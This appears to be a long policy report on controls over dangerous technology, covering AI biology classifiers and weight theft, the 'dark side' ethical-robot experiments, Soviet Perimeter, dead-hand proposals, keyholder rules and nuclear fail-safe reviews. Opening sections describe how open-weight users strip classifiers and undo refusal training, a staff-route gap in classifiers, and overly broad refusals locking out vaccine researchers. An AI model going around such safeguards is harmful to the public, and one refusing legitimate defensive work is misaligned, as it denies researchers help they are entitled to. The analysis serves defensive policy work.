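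The developer has the most access. It can loosen a classifier or approve a user without asking anyone. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to a developer having this power over its customers.

### Stolen and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated, well-funded state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights, but does not believe that such states are prioritizing this. If one succeeded, the extra safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, would not matter, because the two models have the same weights.

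Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so a user who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a skilled user can undo it. The developer can't recall the model or repair every copy after someone finds a weakness.

A developer's realistic choices therefore come before it publishes a model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which also makes the model less useful to honest biologists, or it can decide not to publish. Either way, it should test the model with the refusals removed, because a hostile user would have that version.

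Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. If a freely available model gives equally good help, blocking Claude or ChatGPT mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. If the free models are a year behind, the block delays access to that help by about a year. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomes its attempt to estimate both the total risk and the risk it adds given what other companies offer. The second estimate is useful, but any developer can use it as an excuse by pointing to the others.

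Someone with an unprotected model might still need to order DNA, so DNA screening remains a second barrier, though not a fully independent one. Anthropic tests whether its models can help an order pass screening, and has found that they can meet some of the criteria, but not reliably. It plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

### Refusing the people who work on defences

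The crop exercise shows the harm in refusing too much. The result that worried Anthropic most also showed that generalists with AI could design a defence against a disease, and a vaccine team might benefit in the same way. A classifier that blocks such a team causes a lockout.

Anthropic acknowledges putting broad coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, calls the range of biology questions that trigger the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards.

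In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5, a cheaper model that seemed slightly better at virology. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the original version of one virology test, but on an updated version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Since the order changes with the version of the test, virology scores are a poor reason to treat the two models differently. Anthropic's better argument is that the extra classifiers deal with advanced research, which virology questions do not measure.

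Wrongful refusals are common, but each usually does limited harm that the developer can correct. Misuse that the safeguards fail to stop is probably very rare but could kill a great many people. That difference justifies refusing some harmless requests that resemble the most dangerous ones. However, honest researchers vastly outnumber attackers, and the best-equipped attackers may have other ways to get a model, which weakens the case for such refusals.

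Passing a blocked question to a weaker model is better than refusing outright, since a student with a harmless question still gets an answer. A vaccine laboratory that needs the strongest model benefits less, and for it the wait for an exemption matters most. If approval takes two days, the protection from broad classifiers seems worth the delay, but a three-month wait during an epidemic could do great harm.

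### What independent testing would settle

A new laboratory trial could measure how well the safeguards work. It would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with a current model and its normal safeguards, and one with the same model without safeguards. The difference between the first and third groups would show how much the model helps, and the difference between the two AI groups would show how much of that help the safeguards remove. If about 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial with a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

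Outside testers could also give every developer's classifiers the same harmful and harmless questions, taking the harmless ones from the work of practising biologists. Reporting the rate of wrongful refusals for each field would show whether virologists are wrongly refused often even when the average rate is low.

The contractor episode calls for a different kind of check, in which an inspector sends a harmless test message through every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and partners. The classifiers should recognise and block the message each time. Such a test would probably have found Anthropic's gap within days instead of eleven months. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for an outside review of its risk reports, but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and plans to publish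 a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them.

Inspectors would need this inside access to check security as well. A commentary titled *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI's security standard as so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

Independent testing would do less to settle whether a model has reached CB-2. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic relied on exercises with human participants. Outside experts could repeat these with more teams and add a group without AI. But neither Anthropic nor an outside tester could check in a laboratory whether the models' designs would work, because building a new weapon to find out would be far too dangerous.

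## Can the control itself be used to threaten, watch or lock out?

A safeguard could pass every test for weaknesses and still be dangerous, because its rightful owner can use it against other people. A safeguard designed to act ethically is especially easy to misuse this way, since it must work out what would cause harm in order to prevent it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) used two small humanoid robots to show that a small change can make the same machine cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

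### One line of code

The experiments imitated a shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the human player and the other was her assistant. The floor had two buttons, one that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which. About once a second, its program went through these steps:

1. It listed five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
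2. It guessed where the player was going from the direction of her movement, then predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed.
3. It scored each outcome and chose the action with the highest score, provided that the scores differed enough.

The score was *q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* is the final distance from the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. Vanderelst and Winfield ran three versions of the program, which differed only in whose score it used.

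| Version | Score it maximised | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's | Pointed to the correct button if she headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | The player's, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if she headed for the correct one |

A minus sign was enough because the difficult part is predicting harm, and the same prediction can be used to prevent harm or cause it. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governance backed by law is also needed. They considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling any robot that failed the check, but thought this unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers.

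The player in this very simple demonstration was a robot programmed to believe the assistant, so the experiments don't show how easily a person would be misled. But the main point applies to any machine that calculates what is good for someone.

A defender of ethical locks could reply that a lock has fewer harmful uses than a robot. If someone reversed the verdicts of an ethical lock on a warhead, the lock would open for bad orders and stay shut for good ones, but it still couldn't aim or launch anything. If the weapon also has an ordinary coded lock, and both must open, the reversed lock can't release the weapon by itself. It can remove one layer of protection or block a lawful order, which is serious but much less harmful than what a robot could do.

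This reply works only if the lock can do nothing except refuse. The aggressive robot harmed the player by giving her advice she trusted, without ever touching her, so a lock that also advises its users could harm them in the same way.

Some machine ethicists also want narrow limits. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Poulsen would let machines make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations. Two of his co-authors, Susan and Michael Anderson, would keep people in the loop where the ethics is disputed, as it is for nuclear weapons. Another co-author, Winfield, doubts that it is wise to use ethical machines in the real world at all.

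### Perimeter and what it leaves to people

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also spelled Perimetr and often called Dead Hand, to make sure that its missiles could retaliate even if a first strike had killed the leadership. It was meant to enable a launch, whereas a lock can only prevent one. American submarine missiles were becoming accurate enough to attempt such a strike with only minutes of warning. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

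IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives the reported sequence:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. The system checks its sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks for a working link to the General Staff. If the link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system assumes that officials are alive to order retaliation, and shuts down.
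4. If the link is dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.

The people in the bunker can then launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. On this account, people decide both whether to switch the system on and whether to fire. But those in the bunker would have little information beyond the sensor readings and the silence from Moscow, and they couldn't tell from either who had attacked or why.

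Perimeter may also have been meant to calm Soviet leaders. In Thompson (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, praises it for removing "unique responsibility" from leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This would help explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, since a system meant to frighten the United States would have had to be made public. But Yarynich helped build Perimeter, so he had an obvious reason to describe it as a precaution.

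Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was. The Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed many of them for a study that the National Security Archive released in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch every missile automatically once someone had activated it. Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the General Staff, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, said the leadership had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

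The most likely explanation is that there were two designs, a fully automatic one that the leadership rejected and a partly automatic one that it adopted. The journalist David Hoffman gives a similar account, in which three duty officers make the final decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, instead describes a single man with a launch button.

Perimeter's present condition is even less clear. Thompson said in ABC News's *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was still in place but on lower alert. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised it. Outsiders cannot check whether the people in the bunker kept the same role after the changes. RAND, an American research institute, treats the possibility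 of Perimeter falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that the United States may need an automated system of its own because new weapons give a president less time to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. The paper quotes an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times as fast as sound, might arrive six minutes after launch.

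They find drawbacks in all the other remedies they consider. The United States could make its forces able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles on roads and railways, but many Americans would die before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, but they call this antithetical to American values. It could also place fast weapons near its rivals to try to push them into arms control, but a single nuclear power could prevent this by refusing to take part.

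Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance. An AI system would detect an attack, choose the response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. About five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, added details. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the relevant choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

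In automatic mode, the software still decides whether an attack is happening and which scenario it most resembles, and a real attack may not closely resemble any of them. Lowther and McGiffin are therefore only partly right that the president's earlier choice avoids giving AI the authority to decide. They also want several differently designed algorithms to agree before data move forward, with people stepping in when the algorithms disagree. This is a sensible protection against a fault in one algorithm, but the hardest cases would go back to people after the software had used up some of the few minutes it was supposed to save.

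*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the threat itself. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres, is slower over a long route than an ordinary missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can reach ports but not inland command centres. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been one for decades.

Second, O'Brien doubts that software would cope with false and missing data any better than people. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. An adversary would try to mislead American sensors before a war and would attack them during one. O'Brien also argues that nobody can hold a computer accountable for millions of deaths.

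O'Brien does want AI to help sort intelligence. In 1962, the United States photographed a Soviet ship loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that made the connection sooner would have been very useful and would not have needed any power to launch weapons.

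CSIS, a Washington research centre, accepts that Lowther and McGiffin may be right about the pressure on leaders but rejects their remedy. That seems the best reading of the dispute. Even if a president has only six minutes to decide, ballistic missile submarines at sea should survive to retaliate later, so the main task is to preserve someone with the authority to order it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. These measures would all leave leaders freer to decide than an automatic launch would, and they would be easier to reconcile with American pledges on human control.

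### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin want an automated system to discourage attacks on the United States, but an aggressor could use one to protect a conquest. A state might invade its neighbour and threaten nuclear war against anyone who intervenes. If its opponents can retaliate in kind, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so they may not believe it. Scholars compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

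*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether giving a computer control of the launch would have the same effect. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

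| People surveyed | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; 20 per cent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 per cent without automation |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About nine points lower with automation |

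In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report an effect on public belief of more than 13 points. They refer to over 1,000 citizens, so the figure probably comes from the second public survey.

The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. In the theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without believing the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates when facing a computer, or may have thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither. The MPs also read both versions, whereas each citizen read only one, so some MPs may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The result needs repeating because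 the survey included only 117 MPs.

The description of the automated threat changed between the public surveys in a way that may matter for safety. In the first survey, it stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second survey because a real system might include an override, and the effect on willingness to defy the threat was then no longer significant. The difference could be chance. But a leader with an override can still back down, so a leader who wants the most frightening threat has a reason to leave out the safeguard that would stop a mistaken launch.

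A real leader would also have to convince opponents that the system existed, whereas the survey told people that it did. Governments would not publish the code and would have good reason to bluff. Even with confirmation from intelligence, 42 to 47 per cent of the first public sample supported defying the threat. When Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to Dead Hand in a public post in 2025, President Trump did not back down and announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. However, Medvedev had not made the kind of specific threat that the survey describes.

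### Watching for intentions

A guard that judges intentions needs to observe people. Even in the two-button game, where two robots had only two places to go on a 3 by 2.5 metre floor, Vanderelst and Winfield used four overhead cameras to track them 30 times a second. A guard looking for someone who intended to make a biological weapon might need to follow purchases, messages, travel and laboratory work, and it would have to watch innocent people to find the guilty one. Bringsjord and colleagues' idea of guardian AIs watching a whole city is a modest version of this surveillance.

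The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for monitoring on a larger scale in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 of them today, and ordinary policing would not catch them all in time.

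Bostrom concludes that a civilisation facing such a technology might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and software that interprets the recordings and alerts a human monitor to anything suspicious. He presents this as a possibility to weigh rather than a policy to adopt now, and acknowledges that building such a system would risk tyranny even if its builders did not intend it.

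Monitoring that could stop a lone terrorist could also make a reckless government harder to restrain. Its operators could identify officials who were thinking of refusing an order, and opponents who had not yet organised. This risk is severe because such surveillance would weaken the usual means of removing a tyrant, and a despotism that had it might last a very long time.

Even if the software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, it would produce about 8,000 false suspects a day worldwide. These people could lose their freedom, which is a more serious harm than the delay to an experiment when a DNA order is wrongly flagged.

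Bostrom's argument for total monitoring depends on the discovery of a technology that is easy to make, devastating and impossible to block at any earlier step. Biological weapons do not yet clearly fit that description, because DNA screening offers a way to block them earlier. As long as a necessary material or service comes from a few suppliers, governments can monitor those suppliers instead of everyone. The case for total monitoring would be much stronger if that changed, but so far Bostrom has shown what might follow from such a discovery without showing that one is likely.

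### Lockout by an enemy, an ally or a supplier

An enemy that could use the locks on another country's weapons to block a lawful order could attack without fear of retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz list this among the dangers of hacking. Thompson reports that the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret partly because it feared that the United States would find a way to disable it. Even the suspicion that an enemy could disable a country's weapons could be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose control of its weapons has a reason to use them early.

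The usual defences carry opposite risks. If a weapon stays locked whenever it loses contact with headquarters, an enemy has a reason to cut the connection. If lost contact instead releases the weapon or passes authority to a junior officer, as Perimeter is said to do, a broken connection brings launch closer. Britain uses letters of last resort, sealed instructions that each prime minister leaves aboard the missile submarines in case an attack destroys the government. The letters cannot be hacked from a distance, but a submarine's officers must make the final judgement of whether Britain has been destroyed.

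An ally can impose a lockout lawfully. The American locks on weapons in Europe were partly meant to allow this, and the host countries knew it. Dependence can have a similar effect without any lock. Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy and relies on American support to maintain them. British governments say they can fire the missiles without American permission, but a long dispute could gradually leave Britain without a usable force. In March 2025, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Ukraine's weapons still worked, but its forces lost information that helped them find targets and anticipate attacks.

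A supplier could do the same through software. The server check that Vanderelst and Winfield considered would let whoever ran the server disable every robot at once, and a server failure could disable them all by accident. Similarly, a company or foreign government could revoke a defensive laboratory's exemptions during an epidemic.

### What would limit each use

To counter automated threats, Schwartz and Horowitz propose announcing sanctions in advance against any state that builds an automatic launch system, strengthening forces that can survive a first strike, and agreeing on a legally binding ban that each country also writes into its own law. They also want NATO to rehearse its response to such a threat. They concede that a ban would be extremely hard to verify. This is a serious weakness against a secret system like Perimeter, but it matters less against coercion, because a leader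 who wants to frighten others with an automatic system has to tell them about it. The announcement would be evidence of either a violation or a bluff that deserved the same penalty.

Surveillance is easier to limit before anyone builds the sensors. A system that screens only DNA orders cannot be used to monitor a political meeting, even if its owner wants to. When a government needs to investigate a person, an independent court could approve each case, and the law could require the government to delete the records of people it has cleared. These rules would protect people much less once the government already had cameras everywhere and could ignore the court.

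A buyer could limit the risk of lockout by insisting on being able to run the system for a fixed period without contacting the supplier, or on a rule that the supplier cannot disable it without a third party's consent. But either condition would also make it harder for a supplier or ally to stop an unlawful use. For example, if the United States had given its NATO allies locks that worked without American codes, it could not have used those locks to keep control of the weapons.

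## Design and oversight measures

Most protective measures make one kind of failure less likely and another more likely. For example, if the United States keeps the codes for weapons on an ally's airfield, the ally cannot seize a usable weapon, but it also cannot fire one if the United States fails to respond.

| Failure | Main measure | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Several people must agree; different organisations hold the weapons and the codes | More vetted people on call, and slower decisions | A superior who can appoint or command all of them |
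| Spoofing | Independent sensors and signed data | A second set of sensors, and keys to manage | A fault at the point where the data come together |
| Misuse | Powers limited to one purpose | Slow adaptation to a new threat | An owner who can rewrite the limits |
| Lockout | Recovery routes that staff have rehearsed | Drills and spare keyholders | Capture through the recovery route |

### How many keyholders should agree

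A common protection against capture is to require approval from *k* of *n* keyholders, such as any two of three, for a launch, an exemption, a change to a control's software or a similar act.

Suppose that each keyholder has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that he would approve an order he ought to refuse, and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when a lawful order arrives. These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose too that one keyholder's failure does not make another's more likely.

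Under the two-of-three rule, an unauthorised order succeeds if two or three keyholders are compromised. The chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. A lawful order fails if two or three are unavailable, which has a chance of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. The same method gives the other rows:

| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Unauthorised approval | Lawful order blocked |
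|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 1% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.7% |
| Three of five | about 0.001% | about 0.1% |
| Three of five, all relying on one program | about 0.1% | about 0.1%, if the program never breaks down |

Adding a second keyholder without a spare makes unauthorised approval much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of a lockout. Adding a third keyholder as a spare, so that any two can approve, cuts the chance of a lockout to about 0.7 per cent and raises the chance of unauthorised approval only to about 0.03 per cent. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than a single keyholder, but safer on both counts. The always/never dilemma is therefore less severe than it first appears, provided that the keyholders fail independently.

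The last row of the table drops that assumption. All five keyholders use the same program to check whether an order is genuine, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody has compromised it. If so, all five will approve a forged order in good faith. The chance of unauthorised approval rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.1 per cent, which is higher than if approval required two of three keyholders who check orders independently. Adding keyholders who rely on the same program would not reduce the chance below 0.1 per cent. This is a common-mode failure. If SecureDNA's key servers all run the same software, for example, a single flaw could affect them all.

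People can share a weakness too. Five officials are not independent of a president who can dismiss them, and a single attack may kill all five if they are in the same building.

American safeguards against an unauthorised missile launch depend heavily on crew members acting independently. Two officers must act together in each crew, and two of a squadron's five crews must vote to launch. With the same illustrative odds for each officer, and ignoring codes, the chance of an unauthorised launch is about 0.00001 per cent, and the chance of a blocked order is about 0.04 per cent. But Blair reported that crew members used to sleep on duty. If one officer in each crew could act for both, the chance of an unauthorised launch would rise roughly ten-thousandfold, to about 0.1 per cent, even though the written rule would be the same.

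Separate custody applies the same idea to organisations. France has one chain of people who carry out nuclear orders and another responsible for security. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief on nuclear safeguards, Berghofer (2025) considers this separation crucial. A conspirator would have to recruit people in both chains, who have different superiors and colleagues. But the two organisations must stay in contact during a crisis, and separating them does little to protect against someone who commands both.

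### Sensors, limits and ways back in

The arithmetic for keyholders also applies to sensors. Suppose a warning counts only if satellites and radars both report it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real attack. Both would raise a false alarm together 0.01 per cent of the time, but the combined system would miss 9.75 per cent of real attacks. Adding a third kind of sensor and requiring any two to agree would reduce the misses to about 0.7 per cent. But a third network is expensive, and it has to detect missiles in a physically different way, since a second radar of the same design could also mistake the moon for an attack.

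Signing the data can also cause true readings to fail their check, which happens if a key expires or a protective case is damaged. Operators then have to decide whether to ignore the sensor, which could leave them without information they need, or accept unsigned data, which removes the protection that signing provides.

Misuse is harder to reduce by requiring more people to agree, because the owner may be able to persuade them all. Giving the control few powers is more effective, as with a DNA screen that receives only sequences and customer details. A narrow control is less useful when a new threat appears, which gives its owner a respectable reason to widen it. The limit therefore needs protection from later changes, such as a rule that any new power requires approval from a court or legislature and expires unless renewed.

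Recovering from a lockout requires a backup, such as a spare keyholder, a list of lawful successors or an emergency override, but every backup also gives unauthorised people another way in. If a single person holds an override for the three-of-five system, the chance of unauthorised approval returns to about 1 per cent, and the five keyholders add almost no protection against it. If three other people hold the override and any two must agree, the chance is about 0.03 per cent. Lawful orders would fail less than 0.001 per cent of the time, since both the keyholders and the override would have to be blocked.

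Designers can delay the override for a laboratory waiting for an exemption. The system might notify every keyholder a day before the override takes effect, so that someone can object, but a delay that long would make the override useless to a government under attack.

Staff also have to rehearse the recovery route so that they find problems, such as a successor's expired card, before an emergency. Rehearsals take time and cover only the emergencies that planners thought of. They could also expose real codes, but training codes, like those for American warhead locks, avoid this risk.

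### What should happen when the control cannot decide

A control also needs a default response for when it loses power or contact, or cannot reach an answer. An arming lock should refuse, because leaving one weapon useless is far less serious than an error that could allow a nuclear explosion. Refusal is usually right for a DNA screen too, since delaying an order does far less harm than filling a dangerous one, but an outage would then stop work at every laboratory that depends on the screen.

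In nuclear planning, "fail safe" originally meant that bombers would turn back by default if the radio failed. Berghofer traces one of the term's first known uses to a 1958 memorandum by the chief of staff of the US Air Force, who wanted to launch bombers on alert with "positive assurance" that they would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. Launching early protected the aircraft from destruction on the ground, and the default kept a false alarm from becoming an attack. However, an enemy could also stop a lawful strike by blocking the instruction.

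Missiles cannot turn back after launch, so by default they continue to their targets. A device that could destroy a missile in flight would let operators stop it, but would also create a destruct signal that an enemy would want to learn and use.

Refusal is a contested default for a whole retaliatory force that has lost its link to the leadership. It rewards an enemy who cuts the link, but releasing the weapons would make an ordinary communications fault dangerous. The choice depends partly on how often faults and attacks cut the link. Suppose faults cut it once every ten years and a nuclear attack would cut it once every thousand. A lost link would then be due to a fault about 99 times in 100, so it would be poor evidence of an attack. The signs of nuclear explosions that Perimeter reportedly checks for are much better evidence.

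Hruby and Miller judge automated retaliatory launch highly risky and say that states should avoid it. For a force that can survive for weeks, such as submarines at sea, waiting while people find out what happened is a better default. This would not satisfy a government whose weapons might not survive the first hour. That government would benefit more from making its forces more survivable than from a better rule for what to do when command goes silent.

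### Reviewing the whole system

A fail-safe review examines a state's nuclear weapons, warning systems and command links for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It is a good way to find common-mode failures, which may span parts that different offices manage. According to Berghofer, the United States has carried out two comprehensive reviews and is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states known to have done any.

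The first took place from 1990 to 1992. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, chartered an advisory committee chaired by the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the committee tried to stay independent by hearing from authorities outside government, taking account of dissenting views and using red teams, groups that look for flaws by thinking like an adversary.

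The committee had to assess both halves of the always/never dilemma. It also considered putting coded locks on nuclear weapons at sea and fitting devices that could destroy weapons after launch. A study group identified five approaches to the latter, including "active enable" and "active destruct". Other proposals included stricter reliability standards for personnel, better crisis communications between governments, and sharing some safety technology with other states case by case.

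The review's clearest result is the addition of coded locks to missile submarines. NTI finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon followed this recommendation and finished the work in 1996 or 1997. That fits the account of launch authority in which, until 1997, submarine crews who had lost contact with their superiors could technically launch. The review therefore seems to have closed a real gap, though it took about five years. Much less is public about the other recommendations. The government has released only a redacted report, and there is little information on what happened to the idea of destroying weapons in flight.

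Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* explains that this second review was to cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack. Its aims included preventing the use of nuclear weapons after a false warning.

The second review probably ended in 2024, and Congress probably received a briefing on it. NTI, which worked with Congress on the mandate, states both directly, whereas Berghofer, writing in October 2025, only assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed. Neither describes any findings, and Berghofer noted that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about acting on them. An outsider cannot tell whether the review led to anything comparable to the submarine locks.

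Berghofer calls the reviewers "semi-independent" because they had access to secrets but did not belong to the organisations that run the weapons. A secret system probably can't offer much more independence than this. The weak point is that the defence secretary charters the committee that reviews his own department.

### Proposals for other nuclear states

A state can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone, so reviews are easier to start than arms control. NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. In 2026, NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* called for every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new generation of reviews that take account of AI.

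Berghofer mainly proposes more openness. France already sets out its system of government control in its defence code, reports on it to parliament, and last made a substantial update in 2024 to deal with threats to information systems. She wants France to explain the system to other states. Britain has no equivalent public document, but it has a secretive group that appears to monitor weaknesses across its nuclear forces, and she wants the government to say more about that group's work. She found that Parliament had addressed nuclear safety and security only once in recent years, after Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether Britain would hold a review like the American one.

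She suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty start with a shared glossary. "Fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and French officials tend to reject the term because they regard their system as unique. She admits that Russia and China might not reciprocate, and that some states without nuclear weapons fear such measures will become a substitute for disarmament.

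Berghofer hoped that governments would present papers on their safeguards at the treaty's 2026 review conference. Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that it was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome. Papers would have been useful, but a government can describe its safeguards without testing them. A review by people trying to find faults provides much better evidence, even if the public never reads it.

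### Firebreaks for AI

Governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the pledges give little detail on how the equipment should work. The Firebreaks project, which the Arms Control Association runs with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, aims to fill that gap. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the partners consider existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and plan to develop a menu of specific policies. They then plan to test whether these would suit the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, and ask experts whether they would work in other nuclear-armed states.

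Kimball has put forward proposals of his own:

- Command systems should contain automatic barriers that stop any step towards nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it.
- AI that helps with early warning or launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority.
- Nobody should use AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or to change targets once nuclear weapons have been used.
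- Nuclear-armed states should regularly report their use of AI in command systems, and their precautions, to a standing group of government experts.

In a later editorial, Kimball added independent audits.

Physical separation is the most convincing of these measures. It is much easier for an inspector to check for a cable than to predict how a large AI model will behave, and a later software update cannot add a cable. Separation slows the response because a person has to carry the program's conclusion to the people who act on it. It also does not stop the program from misleading the leader. If the program wrongly reports an attack and the president believes the report, he will give the order himself.

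The ban on software choosing targets would address part of this problem by stopping software from narrowing the president's options, but it would be harder to define. Planners could ask a program to rank airfields by importance and then choose the top ten themselves. A government might then say, correctly in a narrow sense, that people had selected the targets.

The automatic barrier is also an automated control, so it could fail in the same ways as other controls. Somebody might forge the human approval it has to recognise, a maintainer could change what counts as approval, and a fault could block a lawful order. These risks do not make the barrier a bad idea, but it should be built with as much care as a warhead lock, and several maintainers should have to agree to any change.

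The need for such limits depends on how much the system already uses AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. Such analysis falls well short of controlling a launch, but it could shape a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a framework for judging such uses. A single rule for all AI would not distinguish between uses with different effects. AI that processes warning data could give leaders more time, while AI that tracks another country's hidden forces could make that country build more weapons.

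Checking another state's firebreaks would be very difficult. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. The reports that Kimball wants would depend on what each government chose to reveal. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in command systems under human control. This may lead to more public statements, but it does not provide inspectors to check them.

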